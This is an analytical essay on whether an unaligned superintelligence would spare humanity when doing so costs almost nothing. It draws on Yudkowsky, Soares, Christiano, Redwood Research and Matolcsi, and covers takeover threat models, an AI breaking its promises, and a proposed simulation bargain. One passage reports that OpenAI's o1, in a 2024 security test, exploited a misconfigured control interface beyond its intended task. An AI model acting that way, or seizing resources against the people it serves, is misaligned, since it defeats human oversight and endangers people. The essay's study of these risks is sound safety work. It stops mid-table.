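# Would a superintelligence avoid needless harm when avoiding it costs almost nothing?

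## The question and a simple way to test an answer

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human, or than all of humanity together, at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built one. If somebody did and lost control of it, it could in time draw on the energy of many stars, and keeping the human species alive would use only a minute part of that energy. Some people find this reassuring, because humans often avoid doing harm when that takes little sacrifice, and a superintelligence with so many resources would have to sacrifice very little. Others answer that even a small sacrifice needs a motive, and that an agent that does not care about humans will not give up any resources for them, however many it has.

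In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, a structure called a Dyson sphere. If the sphere has no gaps, the AI collects all the sunlight, Earth freezes and everyone on it dies. If the AI leaves a hole pointing at Earth, people go on living, but the AI does "a little worse" because it has very slightly less energy for whatever else it wants to do. Whether the AI would leave the hole is a concrete version of the dispute.

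Whether a superintelligence would avoid needless harm depends on what it wants. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. *Bostrom on superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes final goals as an agent's reason for being, to which it tailors everything else it does. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something when doing it serves another goal. Most people, for example, file their tax returns for instrumental reasons.

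The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom (2012) named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*, where he uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. An AI could have superhuman skill of this kind and want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple mind may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about which minds are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to build. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, conclude that good goals will not appear by themselves as a system gets smarter. Some philosophers reject the thesis because they think great intelligence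 would bring moral motives with it.

### Weighing the price against the care

Two numbers are enough to work out what the builder of the sphere would do. The cost share, c, is the fraction of everything the agent could achieve, as it judges value, that it gives up by sparing humans. The weight, w, is how much more it values existing humans surviving than the best substitute for them, as a fraction of the value it puts on everything else it could achieve.

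Let everything else be worth 1. An agent that kills everyone gets 1. An agent that spares them gives up c and gains w, so it ends with 1 − c + w. Sparing humans is the better option for it exactly when

**w > c**

The same condition appears in ordinary words in *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the page, a superintelligence would use energy to keep people alive only if it cared about that outcome, or its consequences, more than about anything else it could do with that energy.

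We set c at one billionth, a round number for illustration. The true figure depends on physics and on what "sparing" includes.

| Attitude to humans | w | Total if it spares them | Total if it kills them | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | 0 | 0.999999999 | 1 | Kills |
| Slight care, a trillionth | 0.000000000001 | 0.999999999001 | 1 | Kills |
| Slight care, a millionth | 0.000001 | 1.000000999 | 1 | Spares |
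| Hostility, a millionth | −0.000001 | 0.999998999 | 1 | Kills |

The agent with a weight of a trillionth does care about humans, but a thousand times too little to spare them. The agent with a weight of a millionth cares a thousand times more than it needs to, and would still spare them if it had to give up several hundred times as much to do so. Both would look almost wholly unconcerned with humanity from the outside, since each puts practically all of its effort into something else, but the second leaves eight billion people alive.

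Indifference is a weight of exactly zero, so any c above zero outweighs it, however small c is. *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) points out that an indifferent AI does not have to choose between the asteroids and Earth. It can take the asteroids and then take Earth as well. It only has to check whether Earth yields more resources than it would use to collect them.

Having resources to spare also doesn't make the agent likely to be generous, because it could spare them for far too many things. If Anyone Builds It gives the example of keeping a pile of forty-one stones in the house, which would take almost no effort but which hardly anyone does. Yudkowsky makes the point with Bernard Arnault, a billionaire who has about $170 billion and is being asked for $77. People pay small expenses like this because they want the particular thing. If Arnault handed out $77 at random, he would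 be broke before he had paid for three billion things, and there are many more than three billion possible things to pay for, so any particular one would very probably get nothing.

The result changes if sparing humans takes no resources at all. When c and w are both zero, the agent has no preference between the two plans, and its choice depends on how it happens to break ties. An agent that cares at all, even if w is only a trillionth, would spare everyone. A hostile agent would still kill, and in the example above it would give up as much as a millionth of everything it has to do so.

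Hostility and indifference call for different remedies, though people confuse them. Reducing the resources needed to spare people can persuade an agent that cares about them slightly. It won't dissuade an agent that wants them dead, or wants to do something to them that amounts to killing them, such as remodelling their minds without consent. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, treats such wishes as unlikely but possible, because humans figure so prominently in an AI's training that it might end up with preferences about them in particular. A commenter named Paul, replying to Soares's essay, points out that when so few resources are at stake, even a tiny preference will decide the outcome, and that preference could be for sparing people or for harming them.

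### What the numbers hide

The phrase "by its own lights" in the definition of c matters because a billionth of the energy is not always a billionth of the value to the superintelligence.

For many agents, the last unit of a resource is worth less than the first, which economists call diminishing returns. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research group Forethought, proposes training AIs to value resources this way. Such an AI would take a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing, although the gamble is worth $50 on average. For example, if the value it gets from resources grows with their square root, $40 is worth about 6.3 to it and the gamble only 5. If the same AI gave up a billionth of its resources, it would lose about half a billionth of its value, so c is halved. For agents whose returns diminish faster, c would be much smaller still.

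The value of extra resources seldom shrinks to nothing. Bostrom considers an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use spare resources to count them again and again in case it had made a mistake. Each check is worth far less than the one before, but if the agent has no better use for the resources, it will keep acquiring them and checking. Diminishing returns therefore protect people from an agent that cares about them a little, but not from one that gives them no weight, unless its wants are so fully met that more resources would add nothing.

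But impatience makes an AI less likely to spare humans. Much of what it loses by sparing them may be time, because a careful expansion into space is slower than a reckless one. A month's delay hardly matters to an agent that values the far future as highly as the present. But if the agent discounts the future at 5 per cent a year, delaying all its plans by a month loses about 0.4 per cent of their value. That makes c around 0.004, four million times the billionth in the table, and a weight of a millionth is then far too small to match it. Redwood Research adds that impatient AIs also have less to gain from seizing power, if much of its value to them is gone by the time they succeed, so they should be more willing to accept a deal from humans.

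Some agents may also want something from Earth in particular. In his reply to Soares, Paul mentions an AI that cares about turning Earth itself into a giant data centre. Earth holds only a tiny fraction of the galaxy's resources, but c could still be large for that AI.

The weight w counts only the value an AI places on existing humans beyond the best substitute, so it can be zero even if the AI values what humans provide. Suppose an AI enjoys conversation with humans and would give a thousandth of everything to have it. If it can build artificial talkers whose company it likes better, the existing humans add nothing, and w is zero. Soares makes this point when he says an AI would have to enjoy having people around more than any puppets it could make out of their atoms. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a bit about something resembling humans, but he does not count a world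 full of improved copies as one in which humanity survived.

An agent escapes this trap if it values the people who already exist, even if it isn't fond of them. One comment on Redwood Research's post describes an AI that loses one point for each living human it kills, gains 1,000 points from using a star itself, and gains only 10 from giving the star to humans. It would lose eight billion points by killing eight billion people, as many as it would gain from using eight million stars. So it would give up a solar system rather than kill everyone, but it would never give humanity a star it could use itself. The commenter considers such an AI very unlikely, but the example is useful because it shows how an AI could easily pass the test and still leave people with little more than their lives.

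### A trivial loss to one side, a total loss to the other

A merciful answer surely feels natural because the AI would give up almost nothing by sparing humanity, which could otherwise lose everything. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider a related case, a future with digital minds that get far more well-being than humans from each unit of resources. Suppose those minds receive 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans receive 0.01 per cent. This split would achieve about 99.99 per cent of the greatest possible total well-being. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that ordinary humans might still get 90 per cent or more of what they would have had from owning everything, because total resources would be so enormous, so an impartial mediator would readily recommend the split.

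An indifferent AI, though, does not weigh the two losses as a mediator would. Judging that one loss is trivial and the other total requires a common scale, and the standard theory of utility doesn't supply one. Shulman and Bostrom explain that the theory defines the strength of a preference only in relation to the same agent's other preferences. The human loss therefore affects the AI's decision only through w. If w is zero, the loss has no effect, whether eight people would die or eight billion, even if the AI understands perfectly well how much they stand to lose.

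A sacrifice may be easier to justify when it is a small fraction of the total good. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers an AI that tries to fill the universe with pleasure, and suggests that it spare one galaxy, the Milky Way, for humans. The AI would still have a hundred billion other galaxies, so it would lose only a tiny fraction of the good. Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, objects that the fraction is irrelevant because the decision affects only the Milky Way. Sparing it might mean 10²⁴ flourishing beings there instead of 10⁴⁵ even happier ones, and pleasure in other galaxies does not make up the difference. Haggstrom compares the argument to excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive. He admits that he shares Bostrom's preference for sparing the galaxy, and that the fractional argument might tempt even him.

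His objection is strong against any agent whose goal simply adds up the value of its resources. Such an agent values the last galaxy as much as any other of the same size, and will want something in return for giving it up.

### Three routes to restraint

An AI might spare humans because doing so serves some other goal. They might be useful to it, or someone powerful might reward it for leaving them alone. Redwood Research lists aliens the AI might one day meet among those who could reward it. These outside reasons don't change w, but they lower c. If c falls below zero, even an indifferent agent spares people. Such reasons last only as long as the circumstances that produce them. Bostrom describes an AI that wants only to calculate the digits of pi and behaves well while good behaviour gets it more digits. Once it expects to get more digits by destroying humanity, it turns on its makers,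 though its goal hasn't changed.

Restraint might instead come from reason. If needless harm is irrational, or if anyone intelligent enough would see that it is wrong and be motivated to avoid it, then w would be above zero in every sufficiently intelligent agent, whatever its designers had intended. This is the only source of restraint that would follow from intelligence alone. Haggstrom raises the possibility that some unknown principle of nature makes all such minds discover an objective morality and act on it. He guesses that no such principle exists but does not rule it out. Bostrom had already argued that a system could be superb at planning and still lack whatever ability is needed to grasp moral facts fully.

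That leaves care, a positive weight that an AI has because of how people built and trained it. Soares thinks that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable and reflects on its values, is almost as hard as giving it the goals its makers intend. Paul replies that minds form their preferences messily, and that he knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would let anyone be confident the weight will be zero.

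## The sunlight that falls on Earth: what sparing humanity would cost

Yudkowsky wrote his 2024 essay against an argument common among effective accelerationists, or e/accs, who want AI development to go as fast as possible. They argue that the solar system is so big that superintelligences will have no use for Earth's resources and will leave the planet alone. According to TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of deep learning, had earlier told a summit that AIs would realise that most resources lie in space, outside Earth's "thin film of biosphere", and that Earth gets less than a billionth of the Sun's light.

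Yudkowsky agrees that an AI would lose very little by sparing Earth's sunlight. If it left a hole for Earth in its sphere of solar collectors, it would lose 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its energy. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77.18, and he says Arnault would refuse to give that to a stranger who asked. Yudkowsky also doubts that humanity could buy the sunlight. The economic law of comparative advantage shows how even an unproductive country can gain from trade, but it did not keep horses out of glue factories once people had cars.

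### How big the hole has to be

Earth's share of the sunlight depends on two lengths. Earth intercepts light like a flat disc with a radius R of about 6.4 million metres. By the time the light has travelled the distance D from the Sun to Earth, about 150 billion metres, it has spread out over a sphere of that radius. Dividing the area of the disc by the area of the sphere gives

**πR² / 4πD² = R² / 4D² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰**

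or about one part in 2.2 billion, which confirms Yudkowsky's figure.

But the hole has to follow Earth around its orbit. A swarm of separate collectors could do this if each one turned edge-on as it crossed the line between the Sun and Earth. The AI could instead leave a permanent gap as wide as Earth and as long as its orbit. The gap's share of the sphere would be (2πD × 2R) / 4πD², or R/D, which is about 4.3 × 10⁻⁵. This is about 94,000 times the moving hole's share.

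Both calculations treat the Sun as a point, but it is about 109 times as wide as Earth. Light heading for Earth from opposite edges of the Sun crosses the sphere in different places, so the openings have to be wider. In a sphere at Mercury's distance, the moving hole would take up about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the surface and the fixed strip about 0.7 per cent. Nearly all the light that escaped would miss Earth. To bring the loss back down towards 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, the AI would have to build a second layer of collectors beyond Earth's orbit to catch that light.

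Waste heat is a harder problem. Collectors that absorb sunlight eventually give off the same energy as heat, unless the AI stores it or beams it away. If a sphere inside Earth's orbit radiated its heat evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about as much energy in infrared as it now gets in sunlight. If the sphere were closed, Earth might stay warm, but plants would die in the dark. A hole that let sunlight through to Earth would give the planet roughly twice its usual energy, and it would overheat.

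Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, calculated the effects of using solar panels as the collectors. For life on Earth to survive while the panels stayed cool enough to work well, the sphere would have to extend beyond Earth's orbit, and even then it would warm the planet. A complete sphere would heat Earth by 140 degrees Celsius, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*. Peters's compromise is a partial sphere at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun, which would collect 4 per cent of the Sun's power and warm Earth by less than 3 degrees.

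An AI that could find no better design would have to give up 96 per cent of the sunlight to keep Earth habitable. That figure is probably far too pessimistic, because Peters's design was also limited by the silicon available in the solar system, and a superintelligence might point its radiators away from Earth or put a heat shield in front of the planet. But the $77 covers only the light, and the AI would also have to pay to manage the heat.

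### Other estimates of the price

A superintelligence could spare humans without sparing Earth. Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. That is 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output of about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Growing food under lamps would take much more power than the bodies use, but even a thousandfold increase would raise the share to only two parts in a trillion.

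Other estimates count all the resources the AI could ever reach, which are far more than one star provides. In a reply to Soares beneath *But why would the AI kill us?*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano guesses that an AI could gain between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing humans. Redwood Research also estimates that preserving Earth would take less than a billionth of the AI's resources. It says that the AI would need even less to keep people in shelters or as uploads, which are minds run on a computer from brain scans.

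| What the AI preserves | Main assumption | Share it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Earth's sunlight, with a moving hole | The AI loses only the light that hits Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output |
| Earth's sunlight, with a fixed gap | The gap runs along the whole orbit, and the Sun is a point | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ of the Sun's output |
| Eight billion human bodies | 100 watts each, with nothing for growing food or housing | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output |
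| Living humans (Christiano) | Keeping Earth livable delays the AI by more like a month than a year | 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁹ of all its resources |
| Living humans (Redwood Research) | Keeping people alive slows expansion by probably less than a month | Probably well under 10⁻⁹ of long-run resources |
| Earth's environment (Redwood Research) | Industry does no catastrophic damage to Earth, which costs more than only keeping people alive | Probably less than 10⁻⁹ of long-run resources |
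| Uploads only (Redwood Research) | The AI keeps minds running without their bodies | About 10⁻¹² of long-run resources |

The less "sparing" humanity includes, the fewer resources it takes. An AI that cared about humans by only one part in ten billion might refuse to give up Earth's sunlight but still devote resources to running people as uploads. Redwood Research warns that an AI with very little motivation to spare humans might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping people alive in a shelter. Redwood Research also counts uploading as death if the person did not agree to it and would still object on reflection, so the last row shows the resources needed to save humanity only if people would accept that kind of survival.

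Sparing people also means stopping them from building a rival superintelligence. Soares thinks killing them would be easier than watching them closely enough to prevent it. Christiano replies that even a moderately advanced civilisation could devote much less than a trillionth of its resources to security and have much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from humans. Another commenter suggests assigning several superintelligent police to each human, and argues that they would need little energy compared with the human's body. If so, guarding everyone might multiply the 800 gigawatts several times, but the total would still be a negligible share of the Sun's output.

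### Why a delay may matter more than the sunlight

The first three rows of the table give shares of one star's output, which is very little to an AI that can leave the solar system. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a civilisation that can use a whole star's power could fairly easily launch a project to colonise the entire reachable universe. According to a Rational Animations video script based on their paper, the project would need six hours of the Sun's energy output, and up to four billion galaxies are within reach. If each galaxy has a hundred billion stars, the sunlight that falls on Earth is about 10⁻³⁰ of their total starlight.

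The Sun's energy could be worth more than other starlight because the AI would need it first, to launch its probes. But an AI that left a hole for Earth could make up the lost energy by collecting sunlight for ten microseconds longer than the six hours.

A month's delay is far longer than ten microseconds, and the AI can never fully make up for it, because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies are moving permanently out of reach. As a very rough approximation, suppose all the reachable galaxies slip away at a steady rate over ten billion years. Waiting a month then loses about 8 × 10⁻¹² of them, and waiting a year loses about 10⁻¹⁰. Both figures are tiny and fall within Christiano's range. But as a share of everything the AI could reach, the loss from a month's delay is still about ten billion billion times as large as the loss of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

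Sparing humans would delay the AI because its first factories would be on Earth, and fast-growing industry heats the planet. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) modelled planets where energy use keeps growing exponentially. They found that at 1 per cent growth a year, waste heat could make a planet like Earth uninhabitable within about a thousand years, whether the energy comes from starlight or from fuels on the planet. At that rate, energy use doubles about every 70 years. Humanity now uses roughly 18 trillion watts, and after 13 or 14 doublings it would use as much power as all the sunlight that falls on Earth. If an AI's industry doubled every month, it would reach that level in little more than a year, and people would die well before then.

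Christiano thinks this kind of damage is much more important and much more plausible than the Dyson sphere. An AI with factories growing this fast could wreck the climate before it had put many collectors around the Sun. It could prevent the damage by growing more slowly on Earth until enough of its industry was in space. He guesses the delay would be closer to a month than a year, though he thinks people who expect a much faster takeover should estimate hours or days.

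Soares quotes Yudkowsky's well-known line that people are made of atoms an AI could use for something else. Human bodies contain very few of the available atoms, since eight billion people weigh about 5 × 10¹¹ kilograms, or roughly one part in twelve trillion of Earth's mass. Soares makes a better case about the energy in living things. He estimates, from memory and without rechecking, that burning a square metre of the biosphere would release about ten times as much energy as that square metre collects from the Sun in a day. Even if that held for Earth's whole surface, the total would equal what the Sun emits in less than half a millisecond.

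Soares suggests that an AI that hasn't yet left Earth might still want that energy to speed up its first steps. Christiano agrees that it would help slightly, but considers the gain negligible compared with the delay from keeping Earth livable. So an AI that had no use for anyone's body could still kill everyone as a side effect of building factories quickly. A small amount of care for people would make it slow down, as long as that care outweighed the few weeks it would lose.

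### What Arnault does with his money

One objection to the comparison with Arnault is that he does give money away. After the Notre-Dame fire in 2019, his family and his company LVMH pledged €200 million to rebuild the cathedral, more than two million times what Yudkowsky's imaginary stranger wants. Someone who predicted that such a rich man would spare a little for a good cause would have been right.

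Yudkowsky replies that he meant only that Arnault won't spend even $77 on a goal he has no interest in, not that Arnault has never done any good. Whether Arnault pays depends almost entirely on what he wants rather than how rich he is.

That is a good answer to the e/acc argument, which relies on the size of the solar system and doesn't assume that the AI cares about anyone. But the comparison doesn't show whether an AI would treat humanity as Arnault treats the stranger or as he treated the cathedral. It also makes humanity's request look more arbitrary than it is. The stranger is asking for a gift that billions of other people could also ask for, whereas humans would be asking to keep sunlight they already have, and an AI developed on Earth would know of only one civilisation in that position. This wouldn't matter to an indifferent AI, but it could matter a great deal to one that slightly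 disliked destroying what it found, because humanity would not be competing with billions of other good causes.

Yudkowsky also asks why the solar system would need to be large if somebody could make an AI care. The sunlight that falls on Earth is about 220,000 times the 800 gigawatts human bodies run on, so a caring AI could keep everyone alive on a small part of it. He is right about an AI that cares a lot. The size of the solar system doesn't make an AI care, but it greatly reduces how much the AI has to care to leave the planet as it is. An AI with only Earth's sunlight would have to give up all of it, and would do so only if it valued humans above all its other goals combined. With the whole Sun available, and leaving aside heat and delay, it would need to value them at only half a billionth of the rest.

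### Would an AI stop at enough?

A superintelligence that was content with a few gigawatts would have no reason to surround the Sun. Yudkowsky argues that AI companies are unlikely to end up with one, because they train their systems to solve hard problems, which easygoing systems don't do.

Yudkowsky's example is a security test from 2024, in which an early version of OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a program and find a hidden piece of text. A fault in the test had kept the program from starting. The model scanned the network, found a control interface that the testers had set up wrongly, and used it to start a new copy of the program with an instruction to print the text. OpenAI had rewarded the model for chains of reasoning that reached correct answers, and in his view this taught it to notice errors, back up and try another way. He compares it with the chess program Stockfish, which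 has no emotions and still fights for every pawn. Someone could build a version that gave pawns away once a win was certain, but it wouldn't be any simpler to build.

The example shows persistence but not a drive for unlimited resources, because the model worked hard to get one piece of text and its task was complete once it had it. DeepMind's AlphaGo was designed to maximise its chance of winning at Go, not its margin, and when it was far ahead it often played moves that gave up points. A superintelligence with a goal of that kind might leave a lot of sunlight uncollected. Humans couldn't rely on this, though, because AlphaGo didn't give up points out of concern for its opponent, and it would have kept them if they had improved its chances even slightly.

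Yudkowsky's more technical argument is that a contented AI might build a much more ambitious one. Suppose an AI accepts any plan with at least a 99 per cent chance of reaching its modest goal. It could do the work itself, or it could build a second AI that pursues the goal as hard as possible and uses every available resource to make success more certain. Both plans pass the 99 per cent test. Building the second AI might even take less effort than doing the work, just as a very lazy person might create hard-working genies if given the chance.

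So contentment alone doesn't rule out a Dyson sphere, though a contented AI might instead choose the modest plan, which passes the same test, if it thought of that plan first. An AI that also wanted to limit its effects on the world would have a reason to reject the ambitious successor, but its designers would have to give it that desire, and it would have to keep the desire as it rewrote its own code.

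An AI might also have many goals. Yudkowsky thinks training could produce perhaps a hundred wants, and that at least one would probably be open-ended, so that the AI could always satisfy it a little better with a little more energy. He considers goals without limits on space, time and effort simpler than goals with them. If each of the hundred wants had only a 1 per cent chance of being open-ended, and the chances were independent, there would still be about a 63 per cent chance that at least one was. But the same reasoning also supports the view of Christiano, who expects AIs to have messy preferences. Among a hundred accidental wants, one might be for existing people to go on living.

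Nobody has ever offered the universe to the many people who seem content with a quiet life. Yudkowsky gives this answer to the hope that an AI would be content with one too. We can't infer from how these people live that they wouldn't use that much power if they had it.

Even if one company built a contented superintelligence, other companies could build something more ambitious. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that escapes from OpenAI into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and never bothers anyone. OpenAI would treat this as a failure and build another AI. If OpenAI stopped, Meta or one of a dozen start-ups would continue, because a more ambitious system makes more money. He thinks only an international treaty that shuts down the development of superintelligence everywhere could prevent this.

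At least one developer says it wants to use all of the Sun's power. Pashankar and Grush (2026) report in *SpaceX seeks FCC nod to build data center constellation in space* that SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites as orbital data centres for AI. The company called the project a first step towards a civilisation that "can harness the Sun's full power". When SpaceX merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI days later, Musk described their mission as "scaling to make a sentient sun", according to Fortune (2026). Even if each satellite collected a megawatt, which is more than the International Space Station's solar panels produce, the million together would take less than three parts in a thousand trillion of the Sun's output. Still, SpaceX's ambition is a reason to doubt that developers will be satisfied with AIs that want very little. It isn't evidence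 that the company's AI would be indifferent to people, since SpaceX also says it wants to serve billions of them.

The same problem arises among the AIs. Redwood Research acknowledges that some may not want to expand quickly, perhaps because they dislike change. But if several AIs hold power and a few of them want fast growth, it will happen unless the AIs agree on limits or the others fight it.

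Competition can also greatly increase what an AI gives up by sparing humans. Suppose two equally powerful AIs each double their industry every month, and each will eventually control resources in proportion to its size. If one pauses for a month to protect Earth, it ends up half the size of its rival and gets a third of everything instead of half. It loses a third of what it would have had, so c is about 0.33. Even a one-day pause would lose it more than 1 per cent. Christiano thinks this kind of conflict, in which AIs have to grow fast or take resources from humans to win, is the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks it is easier for a single AI to gain a decisive lead. If he is right, the winner could wait a month for humanity's sake without falling behind a rival, but it would do so only if it cared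 enough.

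## Horses, ants and simulated worlds: restraint in exchange for something

An AI that doesn't care about humans might still spare them if it got something in return. Humans could offer it something themselves, by working for it or selling it things. Aliens, or humans in another part of reality who built a safer AI, could also offer it something on their behalf. A large enough benefit would push c below zero, so even an indifferent AI would accept the trade.

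### What trade guarantees

People who expect an AI to trade with humans often appeal to the law of comparative advantage. Yudkowsky explains it with two imaginary countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, which each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia is faster at making both.

| Hours of work | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| To make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| To get 30 of each without trade | 26 | 50 |
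| To get 30 of each with trade | 25 | 45 |

When they trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, while Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns. Freedonia then swaps 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Both countries end up with what they wanted, but Freedonia works one hour less and Sylvania works five hours less.

Both countries gain from trade because they give up different numbers of buns to make a hot dog. Making one hot dog takes Freedonia as long as making 2.25 buns, and takes Sylvania as long as making 1.5. Any price between those two numbers benefits both, and in the example they trade at two buns per hot dog.

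The example leaves out the land the Sylvanians need to survive. Suppose Freedonia could save three hours of work by growing wheat on that land, but only one hour by trading with Sylvania. If Freedonia can take the land without much of a fight, it does better by taking it, and the Sylvanians starve even though they have a comparative advantage in hot dogs.

Let v be what the stronger side gains from a partner's work after paying for it, and let u be what it could gain by putting the partner's land, food and energy to another use. If it can simply take those things, trade gives it a reason to keep the partner alive only when

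**v > u**

Comparative advantage is a reason to expect v to be above zero, even between very unequal partners, but it puts no limit on u. Yudkowsky makes the same point about the Europeans who reached the Americas, for whom the inhabitants' labour wasn't necessarily worth more than the land. He thinks it would be rather odd if humans could use Earth's sunlight to make more of what a superintelligence values than the superintelligence could make with it.

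A seller also has to offer a better deal than other sellers. Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to sell Bernard Arnault an Oreo for $77. Even if the Oreo were worth that much to Arnault, he could buy one elsewhere for far less.

### Horses and the price of hay

The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, and only about 3 million by 1960. Cars, lorries and tractors had taken over their work. Horses could still pull a plough as well as before, but their work was no longer worth the cost of keeping them.

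Suppose a horse does $3 worth of work a day and eats $2 worth of hay. Then a tractor appears that does the same work for $1. Nobody will now pay more than $1 for the horse's work, but the hay still costs $2, so the owner loses a dollar every day he keeps the horse. The horse can still do useful work, and a farmer would use it if it needed no food. Feeding the animals also took up land. Before tractors spread, roughly a quarter of American cropland grew feed for horses and mules, and farmers who got rid of their animals could use that land to grow something to sell.

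Humans own things, which gives them an advantage that horses lacked. A landlord can live well without working, as long as the tenants have to pay rent. If a superintelligence respected human property, people could live on the income from a very small part of its economy, even if nobody wanted their labour.

But someone would have to make the superintelligence keep its side of the deal. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep its word, because humans couldn't punish it for breaking a promise. It also argues that a superintelligence is unlikely to have anything like a human sense of honour. An AI might make a deal early on, while it still needed people to run its power stations. Redwood Research suggests that avoiding killings could help an AI keep human allies for a transitional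 period. But once robots could do the work, an indifferent AI would honour the deal only if it had somehow bound itself to do so.

### Why humans don't hire ants

People who think an AI wouldn't trade with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. In *We Don't Trade with Ants* (2023), the AI researcher Katja Grace replies that ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes or chasing other insects off crops, in exchange for very little food. People don't trade with them because nobody can explain the job to an ant or promise it food for doing it. Humans and AIs can talk to each other, so the comparison doesn't show that they wouldn't trade.

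Grace is right that a huge gap in power doesn't make trade pointless. But being able to talk to ants would raise only v. A builder who wanted to dig foundations where a nest stood might pay the ants to move, if that was easier than digging them up, but he wouldn't give up the house because they were good at cleaning pipes.

Soares wrote *But why would the AI kill us?* partly as a response to Grace. He addresses the objection that humans keep cows alive because cows are useful. He thinks a big reason we keep them is that nobody yet knows how to turn a cow's parts into something more useful. People are trying to grow meat in laboratories, and if they succeed, the number of cows may collapse as the number of horses did. He argues that a sufficiently capable AI would take humans apart once it could turn their atoms into a better trading partner, or into a drone that works without payment.

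This makes v > u very hard to satisfy. If the AI can build a better worker from the resources a human uses, u includes everything the better worker would produce. Humans would then be worth keeping only if they were the best possible use of their own food and atoms, and Soares thinks they probably aren't. His argument depends on very advanced technology, though. Humans have kept cattle for thousands of years and still can't build anything that does a cow's job better, so an AI that had just taken power might have good reasons to keep people for a while.

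One reader of the essay adds that humans might be valuable to the AI for science. But an AI could probably learn what it wanted from a few people, or from detailed records of their brains. The only thing substitutes couldn't provide is the original humans themselves, and that would matter to an indifferent AI only if someone else would trade something for them.

### A reward for sparing simulated people

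Someone an AI never meets might reward it for sparing humans. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, traces the idea to a 2007 message board post by Rolf Nelson. Bostrom later discussed it briefly in *Superintelligence*. Matolcsi wrote his detailed version in response to Soares, who had argued that clever reasoning about simulations wouldn't save humanity.

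Matolcsi imagines a future in which humanity builds a superintelligence that does what people want, and then settles a large part of the universe. He proposes that people then use a little of their wealth to run many simulations of societies that are about to build a powerful AI. The simulations would have to be good enough to fool an AI that could take over a planet but hadn't yet built anything much smarter than itself. If computers couldn't run simulations that convincing, people could use real planets surrounded by fake stars.

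In some of these simulations, an AI seizes power, and the people running them watch what it does next. To earn the reward, the AI must stop anyone from building a dangerous rival, and then rewrite its own code so that it will never harm humans and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. If it does, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harms people instead, or first tries to find out whether it is in a simulation, it gets at most a computer to run on.

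Suppose an AI seizes power in the real world but can't tell whether it is real or simulated. If successful civilisations run many such simulations, most AIs in its position are simulated, so it has a good reason to change its code to make itself unable to harm people, in case there is a reward. When it later spreads through space, it will become more and more confident that its world is real, since nobody would bother to simulate so much of it, but by then it will already have made the change.

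The proposal can work even if the AI cares about no one, but the simulators must care, because they give up planets they could have used themselves. Matolcsi admits that the proposal involves no real trick, despite his title. People in luckier worlds would be giving up resources to save people in unluckier ones.

The reward also wouldn't protect everyone. Matolcsi would give the full ten planets to an AI that left humans alone, with deductions for each person it killed while taking over, and two planets to one that left only some people alive. An AI racing to seize power before its rivals might accept the deductions. He thinks it probably wouldn't bomb Papua New Guinea for no reason, but that the offer of a few planets wouldn't stop it from bombing the United States if that helped it win.

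### How big the reward has to be

Let p be the AI's credence that it is in one of these simulations, which means how probable it thinks this is. Let r be the reward, measured like c as a fraction of everything the AI could achieve. If the AI spares humans, it gains r with probability p and loses c with probability 1 − p. Sparing them is the better bet when p × r is greater than (1 − p) × c. Since 1 − p is never more than 1, it is always enough that

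**p × r > c**

If Earth costs the AI one planet and the reward is ten, it should spare humans whenever it thinks there is more than a one in ten chance that it is in a simulation. (The exact threshold is one in eleven.)

Ten planets would be far too few if sparing humans also slowed the AI down. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that about one part in five billion of the reachable universe becomes unreachable each year. Matolcsi thinks that if aliens are also claiming territory, the AI could lose up to one part in a hundred million from a year's delay. The table shows the reward an AI would need if it thought it had a one in ten chance of being simulated, assuming a reachable universe of four billion galaxies with a hundred billion stars each.

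| What the AI gives up | c | Smallest reward that works |
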